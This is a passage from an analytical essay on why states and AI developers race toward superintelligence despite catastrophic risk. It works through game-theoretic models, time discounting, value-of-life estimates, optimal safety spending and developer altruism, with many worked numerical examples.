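A state that is well ahead has more reason to be careful. If it would win 88% of the time when both move at equal speed, it would still win 62% of the time if it paused while the other raced. It should therefore pause, whatever its rival does, once the catastrophe is about 1.4 times as bad as winning is good. The state behind it will keep racing until the catastrophe is about 3.6 times as bad, because cutting corners is its only real hope of catching up. Between these two figures, the leader pauses while its rival races, which improves the rival's chance of winning.

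In Roussel and colleagues' model, one of the states still wins safely under a pause, so the pause is closer to careful development than to the moratorium on superintelligence they use the model to support. Under a real moratorium, neither state would win. If a state that broke the moratorium was sure to win, then for the moratorium to hold at a 15% risk, the catastrophe would have to be at least 5.7 times as bad as winning is good, not 1.6 times. The 15% also covers outcomes short of extinction, such as a permanent loss of human control.

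Real governments may not think the catastrophe is that bad. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay based on the paper and published by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, argues that the usual prisoner's-dilemma argument tacitly assumes that the harm from losing control would be smaller than the expected benefit of supremacy. It cites polls, open letters and new government safety institutes as signs that people take that harm more seriously than they did. But it concedes that investment and official rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect to gain more than they risk. A government can also set up a safety institute without being prepared to give up a lead.

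### When losing is as bad as extinction

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume, as people who favour a race do, that superintelligence would let its first owner overpower every other state and that states care above all about their own survival. On those premises, a race is very dangerous even for the leading state. A rival might attack its data centres before the system was finished, a system able to defeat any army might also defeat its makers, and whoever controlled the system might overthrow the government that paid for it. They conclude that each state would rather hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. They call this a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt.

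Their example shows how strong that trust may need to be. In it, the United States thinks that building superintelligence would carry a 10% risk of human extinction. It also thinks that if it refrains, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence and either lose control of it or dominate the United States, and it regards these two outcomes as equally bad. Building is therefore the safer choice for the United States, although it endangers everyone else. The United States would prefer restraint only if it put the chance that China builds below 10%.

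Katzke and Futerman nevertheless say that an agreement could work even if the checks on it were far from perfect. That would be true if building were much more dangerous than in the example. If building had a 60% chance of ending in disaster, whether through war, loss of control or dictatorship, the United States should refrain even if it thought China had an even chance of going ahead. They also expect cheating to be difficult, because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres that satellites could see. They acknowledge that this might change if developers learned to train such systems with much less computing power, or across many separate sites.

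The models give different advice because they make different assumptions about the rival and about what a developer or state achieves by holding back alone:

| | What the rival does | Effect of holding back while the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Tan | Builds for certain | No prize, and the same danger |
| Ikaxas | Builds or refrains | Loses if the rival's system is safe, and faces the same danger |
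| Abraham and colleagues | Accelerates or keeps to a normal pace | A smaller chance of winning, and the same danger |
| Roussel and colleagues | Races or takes full precautions | A smaller chance of winning, and less danger |
| Katzke and Futerman | Builds if it expects the other to | Domination by the rival, or extinction |

The model of Roussel and colleagues is the only one in which holding back against a racing rival makes anyone safer. In it, the careful side can win and prevent the reckless system from doing harm. Under those assumptions, holding back might achieve a great deal if the developer could finish first while taking full precautions, but it would achieve little if the developer were too far behind to win.

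### A belief that helps make itself true

To work out how much risk it adds, a developer must know how likely its rival is to build if the developer itself refrains. It can't observe this while both are racing, because the rival may be building at full speed only because it expects to lose otherwise.

In the example with a prize of 30, suppose each of two developers is 90% likely to build if the other does, but only 20% likely if the other visibly stops. The correct value of r is then 20%, which is below the 30% needed to justify racing. If each instead uses the 90% it has inferred from its rival's behaviour, both race, and each takes the other's racing as proof that it was right.

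Talk about the race can have the same effect. Sharpe complains that some circles treat AGI's arrival as settled and discuss only when it will come and whether anyone can control it. In her 2023 essay for TIME, Grace warns that calling AI an arms race supports the story that researchers and investors need if they want to pursue fame and fortune. She prefers to compare AI to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the riches by stepping carefully, but a person who hears that the others are about to run has a reason to run first.

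Abraham and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which each country's decision to accelerate puts pressure on the others. A developer that joins the race can therefore add more risk than its own system poses, because its rivals may cut their safety work in response. If joining raises the total risk from 20% to 25%, q in the formula should be 25%, even if the developer's own system accounts for only part of the increase.

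This objection has limits. Some rivals would build even if everyone else stopped, because they want the prize or don't believe in the danger. No amount of trust would change r for such a rival. A developer surrounded by frightened rivals also can't make them stop just by losing its own fear. If they will race whatever it does, it is right to expect them to, and the fact that fear started the race doesn't make it safe to leave.

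The more rivals there are, the more likely it is that at least one will build, and one may be enough to cause the catastrophe. If each of ten rivals is independently 80% likely to hold back, the chance that at least one builds is 89%. To keep that chance down to 30%, each would have to be about 96.5% likely to hold back. A developer may therefore be right to expect that some rival will build, even if each particular rival will probably hold back.

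But it also matters which developer goes ahead. If only the least capable of the ten does, it may take years longer than the developer that stopped would have, and safety research could make its system less dangerous in that time. The excuse that rivals will build anyway is also weaker for a developer in the lead than for one at the back. If the leader stops, its rivals have less to copy, which may delay them, and less reason to hurry.

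## Gains that come early and harm that comes late

A founder who builds a dangerous system may collect years of high pay, sell some shares and enjoy public attention long before anything goes wrong. AI Impacts expects that in many scenarios the harm would come at least decades after the decisions that caused it. The delay can make racing more attractive, because most people care less about what happens to them later.

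Economists call giving less weight to later events discounting. At a discount rate of 5% a year, an event next year counts for about 95% as much as it would today, one in three years for 86%, and one in 20 years for 38%.

### What an early gain can justify

Suppose racing gives a founder an immediate gain worth a tenth of their life, which they enjoy whether or not a catastrophe follows. If death would come at once, the founder breaks even at a 10% risk of catastrophe. At a 5% annual discount rate, the break-even risk rises to about 12% if death would come in three years and about 27% if it would come in 20.

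This assumes that death in 20 years would be as bad, when it came, as death today. But a 40-year-old founder who expects to live to 80 would by then have 20 years left to lose instead of 40. Their break-even risk is 20% even without discounting, and about 37% if they discount each year of life at 5%.

Suppose instead that only survivors enjoy the prize, which is worth a tenth of the founder's life and arrives just when the catastrophe would have struck. The break-even risk is then 9.1%, whether that moment is three years away or 20, because discounting shrinks the prize and the loss equally. If the prize arrives ten years after that moment, the break-even risk falls to 5.8%. Unlike such a prize, an early gain can justify even certain death if death comes late enough. At a 5% discount rate, the founder would take the immediate gain even if death were certain to follow 48 years later.

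So discounting favours racing only if enough of the gain arrives before the catastrophe. A 3% discount rate lowered the break-even risk in Bostrom's basic case from 97% to 44% because most of the extra years of life lay centuries away. Bostrom finds that discounting is a reason to launch later if superintelligence only makes life longer. But if it also makes life much better, waiting postpones the better life, and a high enough discount rate becomes a reason to launch sooner.

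The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, put numbers on both effects. They imagine a planner who decides for everyone whether to build AI that makes the economy grow by 30% a year. In one case, AI is certain to cause extinction at a known date. In the other, it either kills everyone immediately or brings rapid growth for good. If every doubling of consumption adds the same wellbeing, the planner's limits are:

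| Discount rate | Earliest date of certain extinction the planner accepts | Highest risk of immediate extinction the planner accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 267 years away | 88% |
| 1% | 85 years away | 69% |
| 3% | 42 years away | 45% |
| 5% | 30 years away | 34% |

The more impatient planner accepts an earlier doom but a smaller immediate risk, because it cares less about the growth that would follow. These figures depend heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value. If each doubling of consumption adds only about 70% as much wellbeing as the one before, the planner accepts an immediate risk of less than 0.3% at all four discount rates, and impatience no longer reliably lowers that risk.

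### Why people discount

Some people simply want good things sooner and bad things later. Economists call this pure time preference.

A founder may also die of something else before the catastrophe. If the chance of that is 1% each year, it adds up to 18% over 20 years. For a catastrophe 20 years away, this alone raises the break-even risk for the immediate gain from 10% to about 12%. It is a sound reason to give later harm less weight, even for someone with perfect patience, but including it in the discount rate as well would count it twice.

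A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill former ministers too, so politicians have a personal reason to care about it even if it would happen after they leave office. They are often accused of ignoring whatever happens after that, which makes sense for a budget deficit that a successor will have to deal with. A short term in office limits the credit and blame a minister can expect while in the job, but it doesn't make their own later death any less bad.

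Investors discount future gains and losses because they could invest their money elsewhere. If they require a return of 15% a year, they treat a loss of $100 in 20 years as a loss of about $6 today. Even a patient founder who needs their money may have to show quick results. But required returns are a poor guide to how much investors mind dying, since an investor can't make up for an early death with a better investment.

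Interest rates have some bearing on how people should value their own safety. *Valuing Future Risks to Life* (Cropper and Sussman, 1990) uses the standard economic model of lifetime saving, in which a person discounts future risks to their own life at the same rate as future consumption. If they can borrow and save freely, this rate is the market rate of interest, roughly because money they don't spend now on safety in old age can earn interest and buy more safety later.

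Alberini, Cropper and colleagues (2006), in *Willingness to pay for mortality risk reductions*, measured the discount rate with surveys in Canada and the United States. They asked roughly 1,350 people aged 40 to 60 whether they would pay a stated price for a product that cut their risk of dying by five in 1,000 over ten years. The ten years began immediately in one version and at age 70 in another. The delay reduced what people would pay by more than 60%. After allowing for each person's estimate of their chance of reaching 70, the researchers estimated the rate at 3.0% to 8.6% in Canada and 1.3% to 5.6% in the United States.

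The 5% in the founder's example is therefore plausible, although nobody in the surveys had to spend real money and the risks were small. It is also typical of models of the whole economy, according to Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*. But they also cite a review of experiments on individuals in which the average was 33%. The founder's break-even risk for the immediate gain varies greatly across this range:

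| Discount rate | Death in 3 years | Death in 10 years | Death in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3% (lowest US estimate) | 10% | 11% | 13% |
| 5% | 12% | 16% | 27% |
| 8.6% (highest Canadian estimate) | 13% | 23% | 52% |
| 33% (average in experiments) | 24% | Any risk | Any risk |

The bottom row is hard to believe because it implies that a typical person would accept certain death in just over eight years in return for an immediate gain worth a tenth of their life. The review found that people's rates depend heavily on context, so it would be a mistake to apply the average to a decision about one's own death.

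### When the danger makes people impatient

*The Paradox of Doom* is mainly about another reason to discount, which is the risk of extinction itself. In its model, a selfish person's chance of being alive after t years is:

(1 − annual risk of extinction)^t × (1 − annual risk of dying from other causes)^t

The person multiplies the value of anything they would enjoy in year t by their chance of still being alive then. If they have a 1% chance of dying each year and see no risk of extinction, a benefit 30 years away counts for 74% of its value. If they come to believe there is also a 2% chance of extinction each year, it counts for only 40%.

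Caring about one's descendants removes only part of this impatience. In a family whose births balance its deaths, someone will be alive to enjoy what a parent saves, so the parent's own mortality is no longer a reason to discount. But extinction would kill the children too, so the risk of it remains a reason. Growiec and Prettner also consider people who value descendants only for the genes they carry. Each child inherits half of a parent's genes, so one birth doesn't fully make up for one death, and personal mortality still causes some impatience.

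Growiec and Prettner conclude that the greater the threat of extinction, the weaker the incentive to invest in preventing it. They argue for this effect on investment in words, because their model contains no investment decision, and they do not fit the model to data. They assume that both annual risks stay constant and that people have no other reason to discount the future. People's discount rate depends on the risk they believe they face, which may be far from the true risk. If they knew the date of extinction for certain, the danger would not change their discount rate, because they would know that extinction would not come sooner.

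They also allow an exception. People who believe that a measure will lower the risk can support it and, once it is in place, become more patient. This exception is important, because the benefit of preventing extinction is survival itself, and people have more to gain from removing a large risk than a small one. Their formula can be used to check this. A selfish person with a 1% annual risk of dying from other causes can expect 100 more years if there is no risk of extinction, but only 50 if that risk is 1% a year and 20 if it is 4%. Three safety measures would add the following number of years:

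| Annual risk of extinction | Remove the risk now | Remove it after 20 years | Cut it by one percentage point now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 33 | 50 |
| 2% | 66 | 36 | 17 |
| 4% | 80 | 29 | 5 |
| 10% | 91 | 9 | 1 |

Contrary to the paradox, a measure that removes the whole risk at once is more valuable when the danger is greater. But if the measure takes 20 years to work, a person facing a 10% annual risk will probably be dead by then. And if it removes only one percentage point of a large risk, the person will probably die from the remaining risk anyway.

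A developer surrounded by reckless rivals may be in this last position. Making its own system safe would add little to its life expectancy, so it has more reason to take what it can while it is alive. This impatience adds to the pressure to race but isn't necessary for it, because the result in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, where the catastrophe cancels out, holds at any discount rate.

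### How soon the catastrophe might come

Forecasts of when AI will become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe differ by about two decades. In the April 2026 version of *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner list expected dates from 2027 to 2047 for AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task. The median forecast on the website Metaculus was 2032. The 2047 date comes from a survey of AI researchers published in 2024, so it may not reflect what those researchers think now.

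Some forecasters have recently moved their predicted dates earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) predicts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In it, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland made a similar change. The project's next update moved the forecasts slightly earlier again.

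None of these is a forecast of a catastrophe, which might follow quickly, decades later or never. But they can show how much the date matters. For a founder deciding in late 2026, with the same immediate gain and a 5% discount rate, the break-even risk would be:

- 11% if the catastrophe would come in mid-2028;
- 13% if it would come in 2032;
- 28% if it would come in 2047;
- 74% if it would come in 2067, 20 years after the latest of the forecast dates.

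On the short forecasts, discounting barely weakens the shared-cost argument, because founders still have to count their own death almost in full. Haggstrom, who is 58, writes about his chances of reaching 65 rather than dying in an AI apocalypse first. Even at a discount rate of 5% a year, a seven-year delay would reduce the weight of his death by less than 30%. On the long forecasts, a founder can accept more than twice the risk they would accept if death were immediate.

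A short horizon also leaves less time to collect the gains. Suppose that instead of a lump sum, racing gives the founder gains worth a hundredth of the value of their life at the end of each year until the date of the possible catastrophe. The break-even risk is then about 2% if that date is two years away and 33% if it is 20 years away. A founder who expects the danger within two years needs very large and quick rewards for racing to be worthwhile.

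AI Impacts published its page in 2022, and its point about decades of delay is weaker if powerful AI is only a few years away. The harm would then have to come long after such AI arrived. That could happen if people hand over resources to AI systems gradually, as in the example of the AI lawyers, but not if a system escaped control soon after its makers switched it on.

Few people can be sure when a catastrophe would come, and given that uncertainty, the earlier possible dates affect the break-even risk most. If a catastrophe would be equally likely to come in three years or in 20, the founder's break-even risk is 16%, which is closer to the 12% for three years than to the 27% for 20.

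A founder can also change course as the danger approaches. Suppose they accept a 25% risk of death in 20 years for an immediate gain. Seventeen years later, they have had the gain and the danger is three years away, so they would give up as much as a fifth of the value of their life to remove it. The best selfish plan is therefore to race for the early gains and stop in time. Discounting can justify going further only if the early steps cannot be reversed, or if the founder expects rivals to make stopping useless.

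### Other people's later deaths

Discounting one's own death is different from discounting the deaths of others. AI Impacts conflates the two when it says that people commonly give future benefits to strangers much less weight than immediate benefits to themselves. Its evidence is that people rarely send much of their wealth to poorer people. This shows how little people will give up for strangers, whether or not the benefit is delayed.

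A founder who accepts a 27% risk of dying in 20 years gets pay and shares in return. Bystanders may be just as impatient, but they don't get the founder's pay or shares, and impatience gives them a reason to accept a later risk only if they gain something early.

The main objection to discounting other people's welfare is that a person's suffering or death is no less bad because it happens later. Parfit (1981) wrote that "a mere difference in timing is in itself morally neutral." He pointed out that at a discount rate of 5% a year, effects on people's welfare next year count more than a thousand times as much as effects in 200 years.

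It can still be reasonable to discount later effects because they are less likely to happen. *The discount rate is not zero*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for discounting future lives by the chance that they will never exist. That rate may be very low. In a discussion on the same forum, *Curious if GWWC takes into account existential risk*, a researcher at the charity Giving What We Can started from an estimated one-in-six chance of an existential catastrophe over a century, which works out at about 0.2% a year. At that rate, an effect in 200 years would keep about 70% of its weight, compared with less than 0.01% at a rate of 5%.

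In *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, Mogensen says moral philosophers broadly agree that the rate of pure time preference should be zero, but he thinks they may have overlooked people's reasons to favour those with whom they have special ties. Parents may do more for their own children than for strangers, and a generation might similarly favour its immediate successors over people in the distant future. Parfit had objected that such ties give no reason to discount grave harms. Mogensen disputes this, but the objection is a serious difficulty for applying his argument to AI. A father may spend more on his daughter's education than on a stranger's, but that doesn't entitle him to risk the stranger's life to pay for it.

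The dispute matters less if the catastrophe would come within the next few decades. If the 80 million expected deaths in the safety-step example would come in 20 years, they count as 30 million deaths today at a 5% annual discount rate, which is still far more than one founder's gain could justify.

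## What everyone else's lives and the future are worth

A catastrophe that kills everyone would kill about eight billion people besides the developer. Developers race partly for money, so comparing their gains with these deaths requires valuing the deaths in money. Economists have a method for doing this, though they designed it for risks much smaller than extinction.

### The price of a small risk

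This is the value of a statistical life, which the earlier examples put at $10 million. It is the total that a large group of people would pay to prevent, on average, one death among them. The US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Mortality Risk Valuation* points out that it is not what anyone would pay to prevent a particular person's certain death.

Researchers estimate the value of a statistical life by asking people what they would pay to cut a small risk, or by observing what they do, such as buying smoke alarms and bike helmets or demanding extra pay to service nuclear reactors. In the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, since updated), the figure rises from $9.1 million for 2012 to $14.2 million for 2025. The round figure of $10 million is therefore a little low for Americans today.

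Suppose a founder does something that adds a one-in-10,000 risk of catastrophe. At $10 million a life, the expected cost is:

| Whose deaths count | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| The founder's | $1,000 |
| Those of 330 million Americans | $330 billion |
| Everyone's, at the American figure | $8 trillion |
| Everyone's, adjusted for income | About $1.3 trillion |

The last row is lower because applying one country's figure to the whole world is questionable. As EPA (2024) explains, the ideal figure would come from the preferences of the people a policy affects. Poor people pay less for safety because they have less money, even if they want to live just as much. In its *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life*, the US Department of Transportation assumes that the figure rises in proportion to income. If the world's average income is a sixth of the American average, the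 same rule gives about $1.7 million a life.

By that rule, however, the life of a founder who consumes 100 times as much as the average American is worth $1 billion. Everyone's lives together are then worth about 13 million times as much as the founder's, instead of eight billion times. The ratio shrinks only because a dollar means less to the founder than to other people. Counting each life equally is a better way to measure how much harm a catastrophe would do.

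The method also works badly for large risks. The EPA says its regulations typically change a person's annual risk of death by at most one in 1,000. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk usually can't pay $10 million to avoid certain death. Eight billion lives valued at the American figure come to $80 quadrillion, which is hundreds of times what the world produces in a year, so no one could actually pay it. That total is useful only for calculating the cost of a small chance of extinction.

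### What people now alive should pay for safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that somebody will build advanced AI and works out how much to spend on making it safer. He starts from Covid-19, which killed roughly 0.3% of people and led Americans to give up about 4% of GDP, the value of everything the country produces in a year. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. The response to Covid-19 shows that a country can give up a great deal to avoid a risk of this size, though Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

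Someone who values their life at $10 million would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person in the United States (about $85,000). If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, they could pay 5% to 10% of their income each year, provided the money removed the whole risk.

It probably wouldn't, so Jones's model includes the effect of the spending. A typical person divides their income between consumption and safety for several years, and then the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. They should spend on safety until another dollar does no more good there than it would if they consumed it. This gives the condition:

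safety spending / consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls if everyone spends 1% more on safety. The value of remaining life is measured in years of consumption. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. With a low effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 1.8%.

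Effectiveness depends on how much people have already spent, so Jones also solves the full model. In his basic case, the risk is 1% if nobody spends anything, and the danger comes in ten years. Money can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

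| Assumption | Share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| Basic case | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% |

Nobody knows which of these assumptions are right, so Jones ran ten million simulations with different combinations. He varied the risk from 0% to 2%, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the share of the risk that spending could remove from none to all. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%.

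Spending nothing is best when the first dollar each person spends on safety gets them back less than a dollar's worth of safety. In the basic case, a 40-year-old will have about 30 years left when the danger comes, and those years are worth about 120 years of consumption today. Removing half of a 1% risk is therefore worth 0.6 years of consumption. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, so multiplying 0.6 by ten years and by one half gives 3, or roughly $3 in safety for the first dollar. People would get back only 60 cents if spending were a fifth as effective, or 30 cents if the risk were 0.1%, and in either case they should spend nothing.

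Jones's range for the risk is cautious. He cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, average optimal spending rose to 20.7% of GDP, and spending nothing was best in only 13% of the simulations.

Jones has no data on how much safety the money would buy, which is much harder to estimate, so he assumes a wide range. One percent of American GDP is about $280 billion a year, and it is unclear whether safety research could use that much well. His results are therefore stronger evidence that removing the risk is worth a great deal than that anyone knows how to spend 8% of GDP effectively on removing it.

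Jones calls the calculation selfish because it leaves out future generations. But in the model, everyone spends the same amount, so the $3 return depends on everyone contributing. If only one of 330 million Americans contributed a dollar, that person would get back about a hundred-millionth of a dollar in safety. A perfectly selfish person might therefore vote for a 15.8% tax but donate nothing voluntarily.

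A developer has far more influence on the risk than a taxpayer, but most of the benefit of its safety work also goes to other people. Jones says AI labs' actions clearly have huge externalities. He asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research, but he doesn't work out an answer.

### What a government would count

A government can make everyone contribute. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that even a US government that cared only about Americans alive today should do much more to prevent nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They propose measures including AI safety research, new vaccines, and monitoring wastewater for unfamiliar germs. They expect all the measures together to cost less than $400 billion over ten years.

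If these measures lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points over the decade, they save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays everything at the start and gets the benefit only ten years later. Discounting at 7% a year reduces the benefit to $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive.

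Most of these assumptions make the measures look worse than they probably are. With a central value for a life, a 3% discount rate and the 0.5-point reduction that Shulman and Thornley think more likely, the benefits are over 20 times the cost. Both figures for the reduction are judgements, but even if the 0.1-point figure is about a fifth too high, the measures would still be worth their cost to Americans now alive.

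A government that weighs only its own citizens' deaths against the benefits of racing still leaves out most of the loss. About 4% of the world's people are American, so a US government that did this would ignore the other 96%. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, a $1 trillion measure that achieved the same 0.1-point reduction would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

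Andrew Leigh's lecture, published by the Australian Treasury, explains why countries may not share the cost of making the world safer. Each country benefits no matter who pays, so each has a reason to wait for the others. Companies and states similarly have a reason to invest more in powerful technology than in safeguards, because they keep much of the technology's profit or military advantage, while their rivals also benefit from the safeguards.

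Leigh also thinks governments find prevention politically unrewarding, because ministers get attention for responding to a disaster, while spending money to prevent one produces no visible result. Voters have little reason to learn about the danger, since one vote is unlikely to change anything. The risk is also hard to estimate. Insurers can price house fires because they know from past fires that about one house in 300 catches fire each year, but there is no such record for extinction.

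Leigh thinks governments should ask how a new technology changes the annual risk of extinction, as well as how it affects jobs and growth. He says a country that doubles both its GDP and its risk of extinction has made a much less impressive bargain than its national accounts suggest. He uses Jones's results to show that this concern doesn't depend on unusual moral views.

### People who might live later

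The calculations so far leave out everyone who would be born if the catastrophe didn't happen. In one version of his model, Jones counts one future generation as large as the present population, and values a newborn's life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. The loss from extinction is then three times as large, and the best level of safety spending rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. With ten such generations, the loss would be 21 times as large.

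Bostrom (2003) considers a far larger future in *Astronomical Waste*. He estimates that the group of galaxies around our own contains about ten trillion stars, and supposes that ten billion people could live around each. On these figures, every second of delay in settling the stars loses more than ten trillion potential lives. The number would be much higher if computers could run simulated minds.

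Bostrom concludes from this that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than building powerful technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years wastes only a tiny part of what humanity could have, whereas extinction wastes all of it. He calculates that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. A one-year delay would therefore be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by one in a billion.

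The conclusion depends on whether it is bad for possible people never to exist. On the total view, an outcome is better if it contains more wellbeing, so extinction is bad partly because it prevents good lives. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. Extinction is still terrible for the people who die, but preventing future lives harms nobody.

The conclusion about delay is very different on a person-affecting view. Bostrom first supposes that nobody now alive would live to enjoy the settlement of space. Extinction would then shorten each person's life by about 40 years. He considers this a very large disaster, but one comparable in scale to world poverty and disease, so preventing it would be one important aim among several. If new technology might instead let some people now alive live for an extremely long time, speed also becomes important,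 because more of them die of old age with each year of delay.

In the basic case of Bostrom's 2026 timing paper, which counts only existing people, another year of waiting is worthwhile if it removes about two percentage points of risk. On the total view in *Astronomical Waste*, which also counts possible future people, a reduction 20 million times smaller would be enough. Someone who takes the total view therefore has much more reason to wait than someone who counts only the people now alive.

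Leigh takes the total view seriously, though he acknowledges its difficulties. He describes the unborn as stakeholders without representatives. They can't vote, bargain, buy insurance, sue or pay us to be careful, so policy reflects their interests only as far as people alive today care about them.

This argument is simpler for climate change than for extinction. People who live in a hotter world will suffer from it, so a polluter today imposes an externality on them. If humanity dies out, there will be no future people to be harmed. A developer who risks extinction still imposes an externality on the eight billion people now alive, but saying that it also imposes one on the unborn requires accepting something like the total view.

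Shulman and Thornley accept that many people reject the premise that the loss of future generations would be overwhelmingly bad. They also object that if future lives were that important, a government should demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens to reduce the risk of extinction very slightly. It might pay researchers large salaries to stop working on risky technologies, or cut pensions and medical care to fund sealed colonies whose residents would train to rebuild civilisation. Voters wouldn't put up with such policies for long.

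Shulman and Thornley would therefore have governments fund whatever passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. Longtermists, who are particularly concerned that humanity's distant future goes well, would fund more if they could set policy themselves. But Shulman and Thornley expect their own policy to reduce the risk of extinction by almost as much as the longtermists' would, because the best measures pass the ordinary test anyway and further measures add less.

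They illustrate this with an engineered germ that has a 10% chance of spreading and, if it spreads, a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, for a total risk of 1%. A measure that halves the chance of spreading removes half a percentage point. A second measure that halves the danger once the germ has spread would also remove half a point on its own, but it removes only a quarter of a point after the first measure.

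Ordinary cost-benefit tests do undervalue measures that mainly help people in the distant future, such as refuges where a few survivors could restart civilisation. Shulman and Thornley suggest paying for these according to how much citizens care about the future. If each American were willing to give $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

### How much altruism it takes

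Selfish developers would ignore all these losses, but real ones probably care about other people at least a little. Suppose a developer gives each stranger's life one billionth of the weight it gives its own. Eight billion strangers then count for eight lives, so a catastrophe is nine times as bad for the developer as its own death. If the prize is worth one life to the developer, the break-even risk falls from 50% to 10%. Other weights give:

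| Weight on each stranger's life | Catastrophe compared with the developer's own death | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | Equally bad | 50% |
| One ten-billionth | 1.8 times as bad | 36% |
| One billionth | 9 times as bad | 10% |
| One hundred-millionth | 81 times as bad | 1.2% |
| One millionth | 8,001 times as bad | 0.01% |

Someone who values their own life at $10 million and a stranger's at a billionth of that would give up one cent to save the stranger. Almost anyone would do that for one stranger, but the developer has to do it for eight billion people, which comes to $80 million. Many people who would gladly give the cent would refuse to give $80 million to save everyone, even if they had the money.

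AI Impacts, for example, describes an imaginary developer who is supposed to care a lot about humanity but values its future less than ten times as much as their own career. If the career is worth half of their life to them, humanity's future is worth less than five times their own life. That is less than one billionth of their own life for each person now alive.

A developer that gives each stranger's life one billionth the weight of its own counts everyone's death as the loss of nine lives, which still ignores the equivalent of almost eight billion. Even so, that small weight can change what the developer does. In the earlier safety-step example, a selfish developer would skip the step unless skipping it added more than 1.5 percentage points of risk. With a weight of one billionth on each stranger, that threshold falls to about 0.17 points.

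### When altruism also makes the prize larger

An altruistic developer should also count what other people would gain if it won. Shulman and Thornley make a similar point about public spending. If a cost-benefit test includes people's concern for the benefits others receive but not for the costs others bear, everyone ends up paying more than they want to.

Suppose the prize is worth a ninth of the developer's own life, so that a selfish developer would accept a risk of up to 10%. With a weight of one billionth on each stranger, the break-even risk depends on what a safe win would bring each of them:

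| Gain to each stranger, as a share of the value of their life | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2% |
| 5% | 5.4% |
| 11% | 10% |
| 25% | 19% |

Altruism therefore makes this developer more careful only if strangers would gain less than a ninth of the value of their lives. If they would gain more, perhaps because AI would cure common diseases, an altruistic developer accepts more risk than a selfish one. That isn't necessarily a mistake, since people who stood to gain that much might accept the risk too.

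But the relevant gain is how much better off other people would be if this developer won than they would be otherwise. If a rival would soon bring out the same cures, the gain is close to nothing, and the break-even risk is close to 1.2%. If the developer could achieve the same result more safely by waiting two years, the gain from going ahead now is only that people get treated two years earlier.

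Caring about the distant future has the same double effect. Extinction would destroy that future, but whoever wins the race might also be able to shape it. Suppose a developer cares about the long-term future 100 times as much as about its own life, and ignores the deaths of strangers to keep the numbers simple. The personal part of the prize is still worth a ninth of its life. Its break-even risk depends on how much better it thinks the future would be if it won than if a rival won safely:

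| The future if the developer wins | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| No better | 0.1% |
| 1% better | 1.1% |
| 10% better | 9% |
| Twice as good | 50% |
| Ten times as good | 90% |

If the developer cared about the future a million times as much as about its own life, only the first row would change much, because in the other rows both the prize and the loss would grow. Strong concern for the future therefore makes a developer very cautious if it doesn't mind who wins, but it can have little effect, or even make the developer less cautious, if the developer minds very much.

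A developer may have reason to care who wins, for example if it expects a rival to set up a permanent dictatorship. According to EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, people today usually use that phrase to mean a future that humanity loses or spoils, rather than one that merely comes late. Leigh also mentions an argument that wild animals may suffer so much that human survival matters for them mainly because people might one day help. On that view, the value of survival depends heavily on what the survivors do.

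Still, a developer would need unusual confidence in its own judgement to think the future would be ten times as good under its control. Leigh cites the philosopher William MacAskill's argument that later generations will probably have wiser values than ours. If so, it would be better to leave them free to choose their own future. A developer that wanted this would gain little by controlling the future itself, unless its rival intended to take that choice away from them.

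Two developers may also each believe that the future would be twice as good if it won instead of the other. Both would then accept a risk of up to 50% out of concern for future generations. Someone who would be equally happy with either winner has no such reason to accept the risk.

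## What developers say and do

Several people who run AI companies have said publicly that the technology might kill everyone, so ignorance of the danger can't explain the race. Their statements and decisions give some evidence about how they weigh the rewards of winning, competition from rivals and the risk of their own deaths.

### The risks they admit to

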